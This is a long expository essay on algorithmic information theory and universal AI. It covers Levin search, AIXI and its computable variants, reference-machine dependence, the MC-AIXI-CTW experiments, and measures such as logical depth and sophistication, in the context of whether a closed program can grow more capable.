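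The argument is suggestive, but its evidence is selective because people remember the theorems that someone proved. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years and the work of many mathematicians. Levin acknowledges that such results are collective, and replies that computers can search the same literature. His argument also leaves open how long the guesser is. A language in which useful programs are short may itself have a long description, just as a machine with *Hamlet* built in can print the play from a very short program.

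The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July 2026, is an example of a machine succeeding at this kind of guessing. The conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's language model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions for which this is false. He announced it in a casual social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts.

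The answer is easy to check. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the map, whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and lists three points that it sends to the same place, so the map has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated within a day of the announcement, verifies the map with the proof checker Isabelle.

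Finding the map is much harder. Its formulas have degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients have to cancel (Tao's post mistakenly gives 1,299). A map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three formulas. Tao concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. With one letter per variable, the map takes fewer than 70 characters, or about 270 bits at four bits per character. Trying every string of that length at 10^18 a second would take about 10^55 years.

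With the right idea, however, finding the example takes little searching. Tao rebuilds it from the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why three inputs share an output. Getting a map in three dimensions then requires choosing a slice of the space of cubics. Up to symmetry, there are only three kinds of slice to consider, and one of them works. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that elementary mathematics is enough to find a counterexample. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives further examples in three, four and five dimensions.

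These explanations all came afterwards. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, found it unclear how Alpöge had arrived at the example, apart from using AI. Without a count of the failed attempts, nobody can calculate how much better than chance the model's guesses were. The case supports Levin to the extent that it shows something other than an evolved brain can guess well in mathematics. But Claude Fable 5 is a large language model trained on human writing, so its success doesn't show that a short program could do the same.

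### What a guesser has to know

Levin search works with any rule that assigns each candidate program p a probability P(p). If each program gets a share P(p) of the time, the search finds a solver p that runs in t steps after about t/P(p) steps. The original method uses P(p) = 2^−l(p), where l(p) is the program's length in bits. If a different rule gives the solver a probability of one in a million, the search takes about a million times as long as the solver itself, even if the solver is thousands of bits long.

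Researchers now use language models to make these guesses. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), a model assigns probabilities to possible next steps in a solution. The search divides the number of steps on each path by the path's probability and extends the path with the lowest result. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) has a model propose whole programs that fit a set of examples, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on other examples. The number of programs it needs to try depends on how often the model proposes a good one, whereas the number that blind enumeration needs to try grows exponentially with the program's length.

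*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) calculates how much a solver can speed up its search by learning from past data. Each bit that learning saves in encoding an answer doubles the answer's probability, and so makes the search twice as fast. Saving ten bits makes it 1,024 times faster. The solver must learn at least as many bits from the data as the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up. With unlimited time, it doesn't need to learn anything, because it can find any checkable answer by brute force.

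Their theorem is the closest link so far between how much information a program contains and how well it performs under a time limit. But the speed-up grows exponentially with the number of bits, so a little knowledge can greatly shorten a search. About 270 bits are enough to single out the Jacobian counterexample from all strings of its length. A guesser that did equally well on a million unrelated problems of this size would need about 270 million bits, or 34 megabytes. It would need fewer if the problems shared ideas.

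Achille and Soatto also show that the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q), where q is the process that generates both the data and the new tasks. This limit assumes a solver that starts with the best possible code, which no program can compute, so it does not cap the speed-up of real solvers. Suppose that every answer is the first 1,000 binary digits of π. A solver that starts by treating all 1,000-bit strings as equally likely gains a factor of 2^1,000 from learning this, although a program that prints those digits may need only a few hundred bits.

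A good guesser may therefore need a large file, but its Kolmogorov complexity can be low if computation can produce the information it contains. A short closed program could generate problems, solve them by search, and train a guesser on the solutions. The guesser might fill gigabytes, but the short program would still describe it completely. The program would need a lot of running time, and it would have to start with problems easy enough to solve by blind search but similar enough to harder ones for the solutions to help.

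## AIXI: a short definition of an ideal agent, and the programs built from it

Levin search needs a way to check an answer before giving it. An agent acting in the world often has no such check. A poker player, for example, sees the opponent's cards only after betting. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for problems of this kind. The definition fits on one line and contains no knowledge of any particular task, yet by one well-known measure no agent is more intelligent than AIXI. This seems to show that great ability doesn't need a long description, but the evidence is limited because nobody can run AIXI.

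### The equation

AIXI deals with its environment in steps. At step k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that most if not all tasks requiring intelligence can take this form, with rewards for doing well. Apart from small changes of notation, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action at step t as

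aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^−l(q)

The brackets after each max and Σ show what varies, and m is the number of further steps AIXI plans ahead. The last sum covers every program q that prints exactly the percepts x₁ to xₜ₊ₘ when a universal computer U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q is a possible environment, which takes in actions and prints observations and rewards. The sum excludes any program whose output doesn't match what AIXI has already seen. Each remaining program gets the weight 2^−l(q), where l(q) is its length in bits, as in Levin search. The square brackets contain the total reward over the planning period. Each Σ averages over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each max gives the value of the best action available at that point, on the assumption that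 AIXI will take it. The "arg max" picks the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose that only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that AIXI plans a single step. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left, the longer one predicts a reward of 3 for going right, and each predicts nothing for the other direction, then the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, and AIXI goes left. If the longer program instead predicts a reward of 5, the expected reward for right rises to 1.0 and AIXI goes right. If AIXI then receives nothing, the 12-bit program is permanently ruled out. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any past, which is the first difficulty in computing AIXI.

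The equation contains nothing specific to chess or language, so AIXI has to learn about its environment from percepts. It needs few of them to predict well. Veness and colleagues reproduce a theorem by Hutter that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most 0.69 × K(μ), where μ is the true environment. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the expected total is at most 693, so the expected average over the first million steps is below 0.0007.

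Acting well can take far longer than predicting well. Hutter describes an environment that rewards only one of a great many outputs. Even AIXI may need a million attempts to open a safe with a random 20-bit code. In another of his examples, the first action determines whether the agent is rewarded forever or never, and nothing indicates beforehand which action leads to which outcome. No agent can do well both in that environment and in a version with the outcomes swapped.

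### A scale with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that uses the same weights. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν),

where ν runs over all computable environments and V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect to collect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent scores well if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count for more.

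AIXI has the highest score by construction. The score is a weighted sum of an agent's rewards across all environments, which equals its expected reward in a single environment drawn at random with those weights. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expected reward, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound of the measure by definition. Its top score is informative about intelligence only to the extent that the measure captures intelligence.

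Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI has a "twin sister", which minimises expected reward and gets the lowest possible score on the scale. Its definition is AIXI's with each max changed to min. The best and worst agents on the scale therefore have definitions of equal length, so you can't tell from length alone which is which.

### How incomputable AIXI is

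No program can compute AIXI. Finding the weight of a possible future requires knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually print it, and some run forever without printing anything.

Mathematicians rank incomputable functions by how powerful a hypothetical device a computer would need to compute them. The first-level device, a halting oracle, correctly determines whether any given program stops. The second-level device does the same for programs that use the first, and so on. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, with no fixed end to its lifetime. They prove that a first-level device is not enough to compute it, at least for some choices of U, and that a third-level device is enough.

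The first level matters because an ordinary program can approximate any function that requires no more than that level. The program prints a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have. No program can approximate AIXI even in this way, for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite computation can establish the tie. The original definition also assumes that the environment never stops producing percepts, which is hard to verify. Leike and Hutter fix both problems by defining expected reward differently and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. An ordinary program can approximate the resulting agent through successive guesses.

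No program computes AIXI, so it has no Kolmogorov complexity, and "AIXI is short" can only mean that its definition is short. But some computable agents score arbitrarily close to AIXI. In their paper on universal priors, Leike and Hutter prove this with an agent that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for the first n steps and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If distant rewards count for little, a large enough n makes the difference in score as small as required.

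Such a table may be enormous, but it has a short description. The searching program that finds the best test-taker on a computable test can be adapted to find one. The adapted program contains a number c, just below AIXI's score, written to n binary places. It goes through all finite tables of actions, computes better and better lower bounds on each table's score, stops at the first table whose bound reaches c, and acts according to that table. Its length is n bits, plus a fixed amount of code and a few bits to mark where c ends. Its score is within 2^−n of AIXI's, which is less than a thousandth when n = 10.

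Coming within a thousandth of the top score is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure gives so little weight to complicated environments. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits contributes at most 1/1,024 to the score, so an agent could fail in it completely and still be within a thousandth of the top. The number c needs well over 1,000 places before the score can reflect success or failure in a 1,000-bit environment. This agrees with Legg's theorem that a predictor for all sequences up to a given complexity must be about as complex itself. The sceptics are right that the program's length grows somewhat, but 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. The program would lack time, because there is no useful limit on how long the search takes.

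### AIXItl: a computable version and its running time

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action.

1. Go through all strings up to a chosen length P and keep those that are valid proofs of a particular kind. Each must show that some program, which outputs an action together with an estimate of its future reward, never overestimates that reward.
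2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run all remaining programs for up to t steps each, and take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

AIXItl requires these proofs because nobody can compute the true expected reward, and without them a useless program could win with an inflated estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, judged by these estimates, as every program within the limits that has such a proof. Some good programs may be left out because they lack one.

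AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithm of l × t × P. Limits of around a million bits for l, a trillion steps for t and a billion bits for P take about 90 bits to specify, or somewhat less if they are round numbers. The rest of AIXItl is fixed code, yet AIXItl matches or beats programs of up to a million bits. Because AIXItl is a program, it is a much more direct counterexample to the length ceiling than AIXI.

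AIXItl's running time is about 2^l × t per action, with the same exponential factor as Levin search. Before its first action, it also needs about P² × 2^P steps to check the proofs, and P is normally much larger than l. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force versions of such algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest because they need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains in intelligence.

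Hutter's discussion of encryption shows that a function with a short description can take a very long time to compute. In the RSA cipher, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt messages. A short program can therefore recover the original message from the public key and the encrypted message by factoring the product and then decrypting. AIXI could learn this function from very little data. But factoring is extremely slow with the methods Hutter considers, and he writes that no practical set-up time would be enough for AIXItl to do it.

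### Whether the reference machine hides the information

In the equation, U stands for the universal computer that runs the programs. A sceptic can object that the equation is short only because the complexity is in U, just as a machine with *Hamlet* built in can print the play from a tiny program.

U doesn't have to contain much. An interpreter for a small universal language can be a few hundred bits long when written in another such language, and it contains no knowledge of the world. With any such U, AIXI has the top score on the scale defined by that U. But the objection is stronger if it is about how well AIXI behaves, because that depends heavily on the choice of U.

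In 2003 Hutter described AIXI's dependence on the choice of reference machine as slight. There was some reason to expect this, because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors in pure prediction. By 2015 he and Leike had shown that nothing similar holds for AIXI, and in the abstract of their paper on universal priors they called their results "entirely negative". An agent that only predicts sees the right answer every time, whatever it predicted, but one that acts sees only the consequences of the actions it took. If it starts with a false assumption about some action, it may never take that action and so never discover the mistake.

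Leike and Hutter turn this into a theorem by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. They then construct a universal machine that gives this environment a very high starting probability, say 99%. The machine is still universal because all other environments keep some probability. For AIXI on this machine, any departure from the policy has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so it will keep doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to bring in more than that.

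Experience can't correct the error because, while AIXI does nothing, the punishing environment and the normal one produce the same percepts with the same probabilities. The 99% probability therefore doesn't change, and the bad behaviour can last forever. If the policy is instead a poor predictor that gets one bit in three right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than coin tossing, unless it plans only one step ahead and so ignores later punishment.

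The choice of reference machine affects the Legg–Hutter measure just as drastically. The paper shows that, for a fixed scale, some reference machines put AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost the most intelligent of all on some scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

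Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their dogmatic machines are unnatural, but requiring a machine to be simple doesn't exclude them. Describing the dogmatic machine on an ordinary one takes the descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, plus a constant number of bits. This is very little if the policy is "do nothing". In the opposite direction, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one if the threshold is 0.01. Requiring U to be simple relative to some standard machine would make the result depend on the choice of standard. In 2010, Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but this required a probability distribution over machines that such simulation would leave unchanged, and none exists.

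More exploration helps. BayesExp, an agent Lattimore defined in 2013, takes extra exploratory actions, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter warn that it takes some of these actions even though it can predict that they will be very harmful or dangerous. The agent can also meet this standard of performance by falling into an inescapable trap, because every policy is then equally good. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as another remedy, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real.

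None of this supports the length ceiling. When both machines are described in the language of an ordinary machine, the dogmatic one has the longer description, and the extra bits make the agent worse. The result does refute the claim that AIXI is the best agent in some sense that doesn't depend on a choice of language. A short definition of ideal behaviour requires a reasonable choice of U, and nobody has said exactly what "reasonable" means.

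### A working approximation

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent that directly approximates AIXI. It replaces each of AIXI's two impossible calculations with a manageable one.

AIXI predicts by averaging over all programs, while MC-AIXI-CTW averages over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might assign a probability of 30% to a 1 whenever the last two bits were 1 and then 0. Trees with shorter descriptions get more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. A technique called context tree weighting computes this average exactly. If the trees look back at most D bits, the number of steps per bit grows in proportion to D, whereas averaging over the trees one by one would take about 2^(2^D) steps.

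AIXI plans by considering every possible future. MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some futures from the learned model. The search samples actions that have done well so far more often, and occasionally tries the others. It can stop at any time, and the program then takes the action that currently looks best.

Veness and colleagues tested it on nine small problems. The agent was not given the rules and received observations and rewards only as strings of bits. In Tiger, it must choose between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. It can listen first for a small loss of reward, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it begins seated, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. Kuhn poker is a three-card game, played here against an opponent with an optimal strategy. The table gives the results at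 or near optimal play. Rewards are scaled differently in each problem, so scores can't be compared between rows.

| Problem | Average reward per step | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
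| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock, paper, scissors, biased opponent | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent senses only nearby walls, food and ghosts. The game has about 10^60 states, and the best strategy is unknown. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so would have helped. On the other eight problems, it matched or beat two rival learning programs wherever there were results to compare.

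These are modest achievements. Half a million steps is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random. Veness and colleagues say that the agent will do badly wherever a suffix tree of limited depth predicts badly, and that expecting it to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic. They also had to set the depth of the trees, the planning horizon and the amount of random exploration by hand for each problem.

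The compiled MC-AIXI-CTW program takes up about 3 megabytes, which is an upper limit on its description length, and the same code learned all nine problems. Its play improved with experience and with the number of futures it sampled per action. Increasing that number from 500 to 25,000 changes a single setting and lengthens the program's description by a few bits at most, so the additional ability comes from additional running time.

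The test problems are also short programs. Packaging the agent with a Kuhn poker simulator and a pseudo-random number generator to deal the cards would produce a closed system of little more than 3 megabytes. It would start with random play and become nearly optimal without receiving anything from outside. Under the sceptics' argument, this improvement is possible only if the agent was already longer than near-optimal play requires. It surely was, since a few lines of code can play Kuhn poker perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a closed program can improve, but in a case where the sceptics' premise easily permits it.

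### Work since 2024

Recent research has mostly extended the theory. Much of it concerns Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023 that avoids AIXI's exhaustive planning. AIXI assumes it will take the best action at every future step, so it has to search all the possibilities to find that action. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions from its past behaviour, as it predicts everything else, and then takes the action that looks best given those predictions. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, and later predictions build on the improvement. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI eventually achieves the same expected reward as AIXI under suitable assumptions, provided it explores enough.

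*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that doesn't model the environment. AIQI predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps after each possible action, rounded down to one of M levels, and chooses actions based on these predictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including those that consult the same device. These oracles avoid an infinite regress when agents predict themselves or each other.

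*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses another unrealistic feature of AIXI, its position outside the environment it models. AIXI is incomputable, so none of the programs in its sum could contain AIXI itself or an equal opponent. The paper's embedded agents predict their own actions along with their percepts, so they can treat themselves as part of the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with more general goals and examines when an optimal policy still exists.

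Software has advanced less. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) announces a library that includes AIQI and MC-AIXI-CTW, a design from 2009. It reports that the library's version of MC-AIXI-CTW is faster and uses less memory than two earlier ones. None of this work has yet led to an agent with general abilities close to those of today's language models, which came from a different line of research.

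### Why a running program is better evidence

AIXI shows that a specification of very general ability can be short. But the sceptics' premise concerns programs, and a short specification doesn't guarantee a short program that meets it within a time limit. For example, "a program that finds the prime factors of any 600-digit number within a second" is a short specification, but nobody knows whether any program satisfies it. AIXItl and the table-searching program partly address this problem, because they are real programs with short descriptions. But neither would reach its first action in time to score anything on a test with a deadline.

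AIXI also receives percepts at every step, and most of what it would eventually know comes from them. A sceptic can therefore accept everything said about AIXI and still object that its description length grows as it learns. The objection holds for facts like the random telephone numbers, but not when the environment is itself a short program, like the poker simulator.

Hutter himself raises a more serious doubt. Many researchers believe that intelligence is complicated and consists of many methods and much explicit knowledge. He disagrees in theory, but agrees that a practical system should start with special-purpose algorithms to reduce the computation. He also considers the possibility that evolution has put information in our genes that no short program could work out. His example is Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Its first n digits contain the answers to about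 2^n halting problems in compressed form. If human reasoning relied on such digits, no efficient version of it could be derived from a simple definition such as AIXI's, and a closed program without them could never catch up.

If evolution had given us digits of Ω, that would imply a real length ceiling, but there is no evidence that it did. Natural selection could favour correct digits only if they affected survival, and it is hard to think of a situation in which they would have. A more ordinary possibility is that evolution spent an enormous amount of computation finding efficient methods. That would imply a limit on time rather than length, since a closed program could in principle repeat the work.

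AIXI doesn't show how much of the work a closed program could repeat in practice, because the theory ignores how much computation is needed. A running program has a known file size, a known training time and a score anyone can check, so it can show whether ability can grow with a practical amount of computation. MC-AIXI-CTW has shown this only on toy problems.

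## Logical depth and other measures that count work or structure

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random noise, which is why program B, with its 10,000 random errors, has a longer description than the correct program A. A sceptic could accept this and repair the argument by replacing length with a measure that ignores noise. Theorists have proposed several since the 1980s. Some measure the work needed to produce an object from a short description, and others count only the part of the description that captures the object's structure. The repair would work if better programs needed a higher value of the new measure and a closed program couldn't increase that value.

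### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in a 1988 paper. In its abstract, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he writes that a string of zeros, a random sequence, a perfect crystal and a gas all seem trivial, whereas the human body and the digits of π "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". *There is a deep 1-generic set* (Li, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics paper whose theorems follow from a few basic definitions but might take a long time to work out again.

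Roughly, the logical depth of x is the running time of the shortest program that prints x. But a program a few bits longer might be far faster, so the definition allows a margin of s bits:

depth_s(x) = the minimum of time(p), over all programs p that print x and have l(p) ≤ K(x) + s.

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses this simple form. Bennett's original definition is closely related, but it allows every program that is compressible by at most s bits.

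The margin can greatly affect the measured depth. A very short program for the first million bits of π might take about 10^12 steps. Programs that use fast multiplication need closer to 10^9, but they are longer, perhaps by a kilobyte. With a margin of ten bits, the slow program may be the only one that counts. Widening the margin to a few kilobytes admits the faster programs, which lowers the depth about a thousandfold.

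A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the string and only has to print it.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that logical depth can't grow quickly. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability (*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, a 2012 blog post).

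The first part is easy to prove with Bennett's original definition. Suppose that program p runs for t steps and prints a successor q. Take the fastest program that prints p's source code and is compressible by at most s bits. Put an interpreter in front of it, and the combination prints q. The interpreter adds only a constant c to the number of compressible bits, so, apart from the overhead of interpretation,

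depth_{s+c}(q) ≤ depth_s(p) + t.

Unlike the bound on length, this one includes the running time t, so each step a closed program runs can deepen its successor by at most one step. If p is shallow and q contains results with a depth of 10^18 steps, p must have run for about 10^18 steps, which takes 32 years at a billion steps per second.

Dividing the work among many generations doesn't reduce the total computation required. The bound applies to the whole chain, with t as the total running time, and the margin s grows only by the few bits needed to number the generations.

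Coin tosses don't help much either. Suppose every program that prints a certain object in under 10^18 steps can be compressed by at least 100 bits. If a fast random process happens to produce the object, a fast program can print it by running the same process with the toss results written in. If the rest of that program accounts for 20 of the compressible bits, the toss results must account for the other 80, and only about one sequence in 10^24 is that compressible.

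The law sets only a maximum on the depth a computation can add. If a program counts to 10^18 and then prints a copy of itself, the copy is no deeper than the original. An open system can also skip the computation by copying a deep object that something else has already computed, just as anyone can download Li's mathematics paper in a second, however long its theorems took to find.

### Sophistication and effective complexity

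Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the late 1980s, is a length, but it leaves out the random part of the description. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov. Split a description of x into a program p, which contains the rules, and data d, which contain the arbitrary details. Then

soph_c(x) = the minimum of l(p), over all p and d such that p halts on every input, p prints x from d, and l(p) + l(d) ≤ K(x) + c.

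For coin tosses, p only copies its input, so it is just a few bits long and everything else goes into d. For program B, p contains the rule for addition and a method for decoding a list of exceptions, while d contains the 80,800 bits that locate the errors. A and B therefore have nearly the same sophistication, and B is no longer a counterexample to the sceptics' premise.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity for a similar purpose. It measures the simplest good theory of how x arose, where a theory is a probability distribution M over strings. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, give a precise definition:

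E(x) = the minimum of K(M), over all M for which x is typical and K(M) + H(M) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

H(M) is the entropy of M, the average number of bits needed to pick out one outcome, and Δ is a margin. "Typical" means that M gives x a probability not much below 2^−H(M). For example, a record of a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 469,000 bits. A good theory of it, "a million tosses, 90% heads", takes a few dozen bits, and nearly all the rest is entropy.

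Gell-Mann and Lloyd also let the investigator require the theory to account for particular features. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants a theory of the universe to explain why the fine-structure constant is close to 1/137. This scientist may find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who regards the value as an accident.

The sceptics' argument fails under either measure. A program that prints x without using any data is a permissible choice of p, so the sophistication of x is at most K(x) plus a constant. Ay and colleagues prove a similar bound for effective complexity. The highest-scoring program on a test that a program T can administer has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most K(T) plus a constant, so its sophistication is bounded in the same way. A closed program can't raise its successor's sophistication beyond its own K, but the successor doesn't need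 to exceed that limit to score better.

Coin tosses raise K but almost never raise sophistication. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette show this for any short program that uses randomness in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014). If the program outputs x, the set of all outputs about as probable as x has a short description, which consists of the program and the approximate probability. With overwhelming probability, x is a typical member of that set, so its sophistication is low.

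Some strings of n bits have a sophistication close to n, and Ay and colleagues prove the same for effective complexity. But no physical process is likely to produce such a string, because sophistication is a form of depth measured on a severely compressed scale.

Antunes and colleagues prove this in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* by replacing a depth of d steps with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least d steps and then halts. On this scale, depth and sophistication agree up to terms of order log n, both in their values and in the margins. A program that counts to 10^30 needs only about 100 bits, so an object with a depth of 10^30 steps scores at most about 100. An object scores 1,000 only if producing it takes longer than the running time of almost any halting program under 1,000 bits, including programs that count up to towers of powers.

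Ay and colleagues find a similar jump. Once the effective complexity of a string x of length n exceeds a low threshold, of order log n, its depth must be astronomically large, except for some irregular strings. To prove this, they suppose that x has a nearly shortest program that halts within some time limit that is simple to describe, however long. Then x is typical of the set of strings that have programs that short and that fast. Describing this set takes little more than the program length and the time limit, so the effective complexity of x is small. Below the threshold, depth can be very small, as it is for most random strings.

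### Computational depth

Logical depth fixes how many extra bits a program may have and measures its running time. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, do the reverse. They fix a time limit t and measure the extra bits:

depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x),

where K^t(x), the time-bounded complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Depth in general, as Antunes, Matos and colleagues (2008), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, put it, concerns a trade-off between computation time and excess program length.

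A short closed program can produce an object of great computational depth. For example, it can run every program of up to 998 bits for 2^1000 steps and list the outputs. There are too few such programs to print even half of all 1,000-bit strings, so more than half are missing from the list. Each of the first 2^100 missing strings can be described in little more than 100 bits, by this procedure and the string's position among them. But every program that prints one of these strings within 2^1000 steps has at least 999 bits. The procedure has raised the time-bounded complexity by nearly 900 bits without raising K, though it requires an enormous amount of computation.

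*Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that a fast program can't raise computational depth under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, and that some such assumption is necessary. Bennett's slow growth law for logical depth doesn't need one.

*Computational Depth* also introduces a version in which the time limit applies to each bit separately. The description can be long, but a program must produce any requested bit within t steps. If x is a table of correct answers, K^t(x) is then the size of the smallest file that lets a program answer any question in the table within t steps, and capability under a time limit depends on this size.

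### Four objects compared

The table compares the measures for four n-bit strings. One string lists the best move and the result of perfect play for every legal chess position. There are about 5 × 10^44 such positions, so the string is too long to print. The margins are a few kilobytes, which is large enough to allow programs that use the fastest known algorithms.

| Measure | Zeros | Coin flips | Digits of π | Table of perfect chess |
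|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | about log n at most | about n | about log n at most | a few kilobytes at most |
| Logical depth, in steps | about n | about n | from n to about n(log n)² | from n to a modest multiple of n |
| Sophistication | about log n at most | about log n at most | about log n at most | a few kilobytes at most |
| Effective complexity | about log n at most | about log n at most | about log n at most | a few kilobytes at most |
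| Computational depth, n³ steps for the whole string | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Computational depth, (log n)³ steps for each bit | near 0 | near 0 | *perhaps high* | *expected to be high* |

Every entry except the two in italics is provable if we ignore small constants. The entries for coin flips hold for all but a tiny fraction of sequences.

π and the chess table are less deep than they may seem. Bennett uses π as an example of a deep object, but the fastest algorithms for computing its digits take only slightly longer than printing them. A program can fill in the chess table backwards from finished games, and the work for each position is roughly proportional to its number of legal moves. The work per entry is therefore small, and the total is huge because the table is. Li's stricter definition for infinite sequences requires the gap between K^t and K to grow without limit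 for every computable time bound, so no sequence that a program can print is deep, however slowly the program prints it.

The last row is different because a player at the board needs only one entry at a time. With (log n)³ steps, about three million for chess, the player can't fill in the whole table first. The table is deep if no small file can supply any requested entry that quickly. We only expect the table for ordinary chess to be deep, but we have good evidence for larger boards. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess on boards of every size is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Antunes and colleagues prove in *Computational Depth* that the answers to a computable problem are shallow in this sense exactly when small circuits can solve it. So if the tables for larger and larger boards were shallow, small circuits could solve every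 exponential-time problem, which most theorists doubt. Nobody knows a method that finds a distant digit of π this quickly, or a proof that there isn't one.

### The coffee automaton

None of these measures is practical to calculate, so Aaronson and colleagues used a cruder one to study how structure appears and disappears. They simulated cream mixing into coffee on a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the simulation swapped a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. To estimate the grid's entropy, they compressed a picture of it with gzip and recorded the file size. To estimate its visible structure, they first blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells and sorting the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream.

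The file size of the full picture rose throughout, while the file size of the blurred picture rose and then fell. Partway through, the cream formed irregular tendrils that took many bits to describe even when blurred. The blurred picture's peak file size was roughly proportional to the grid's side length, and the time to reach it was roughly proportional to the number of cells.

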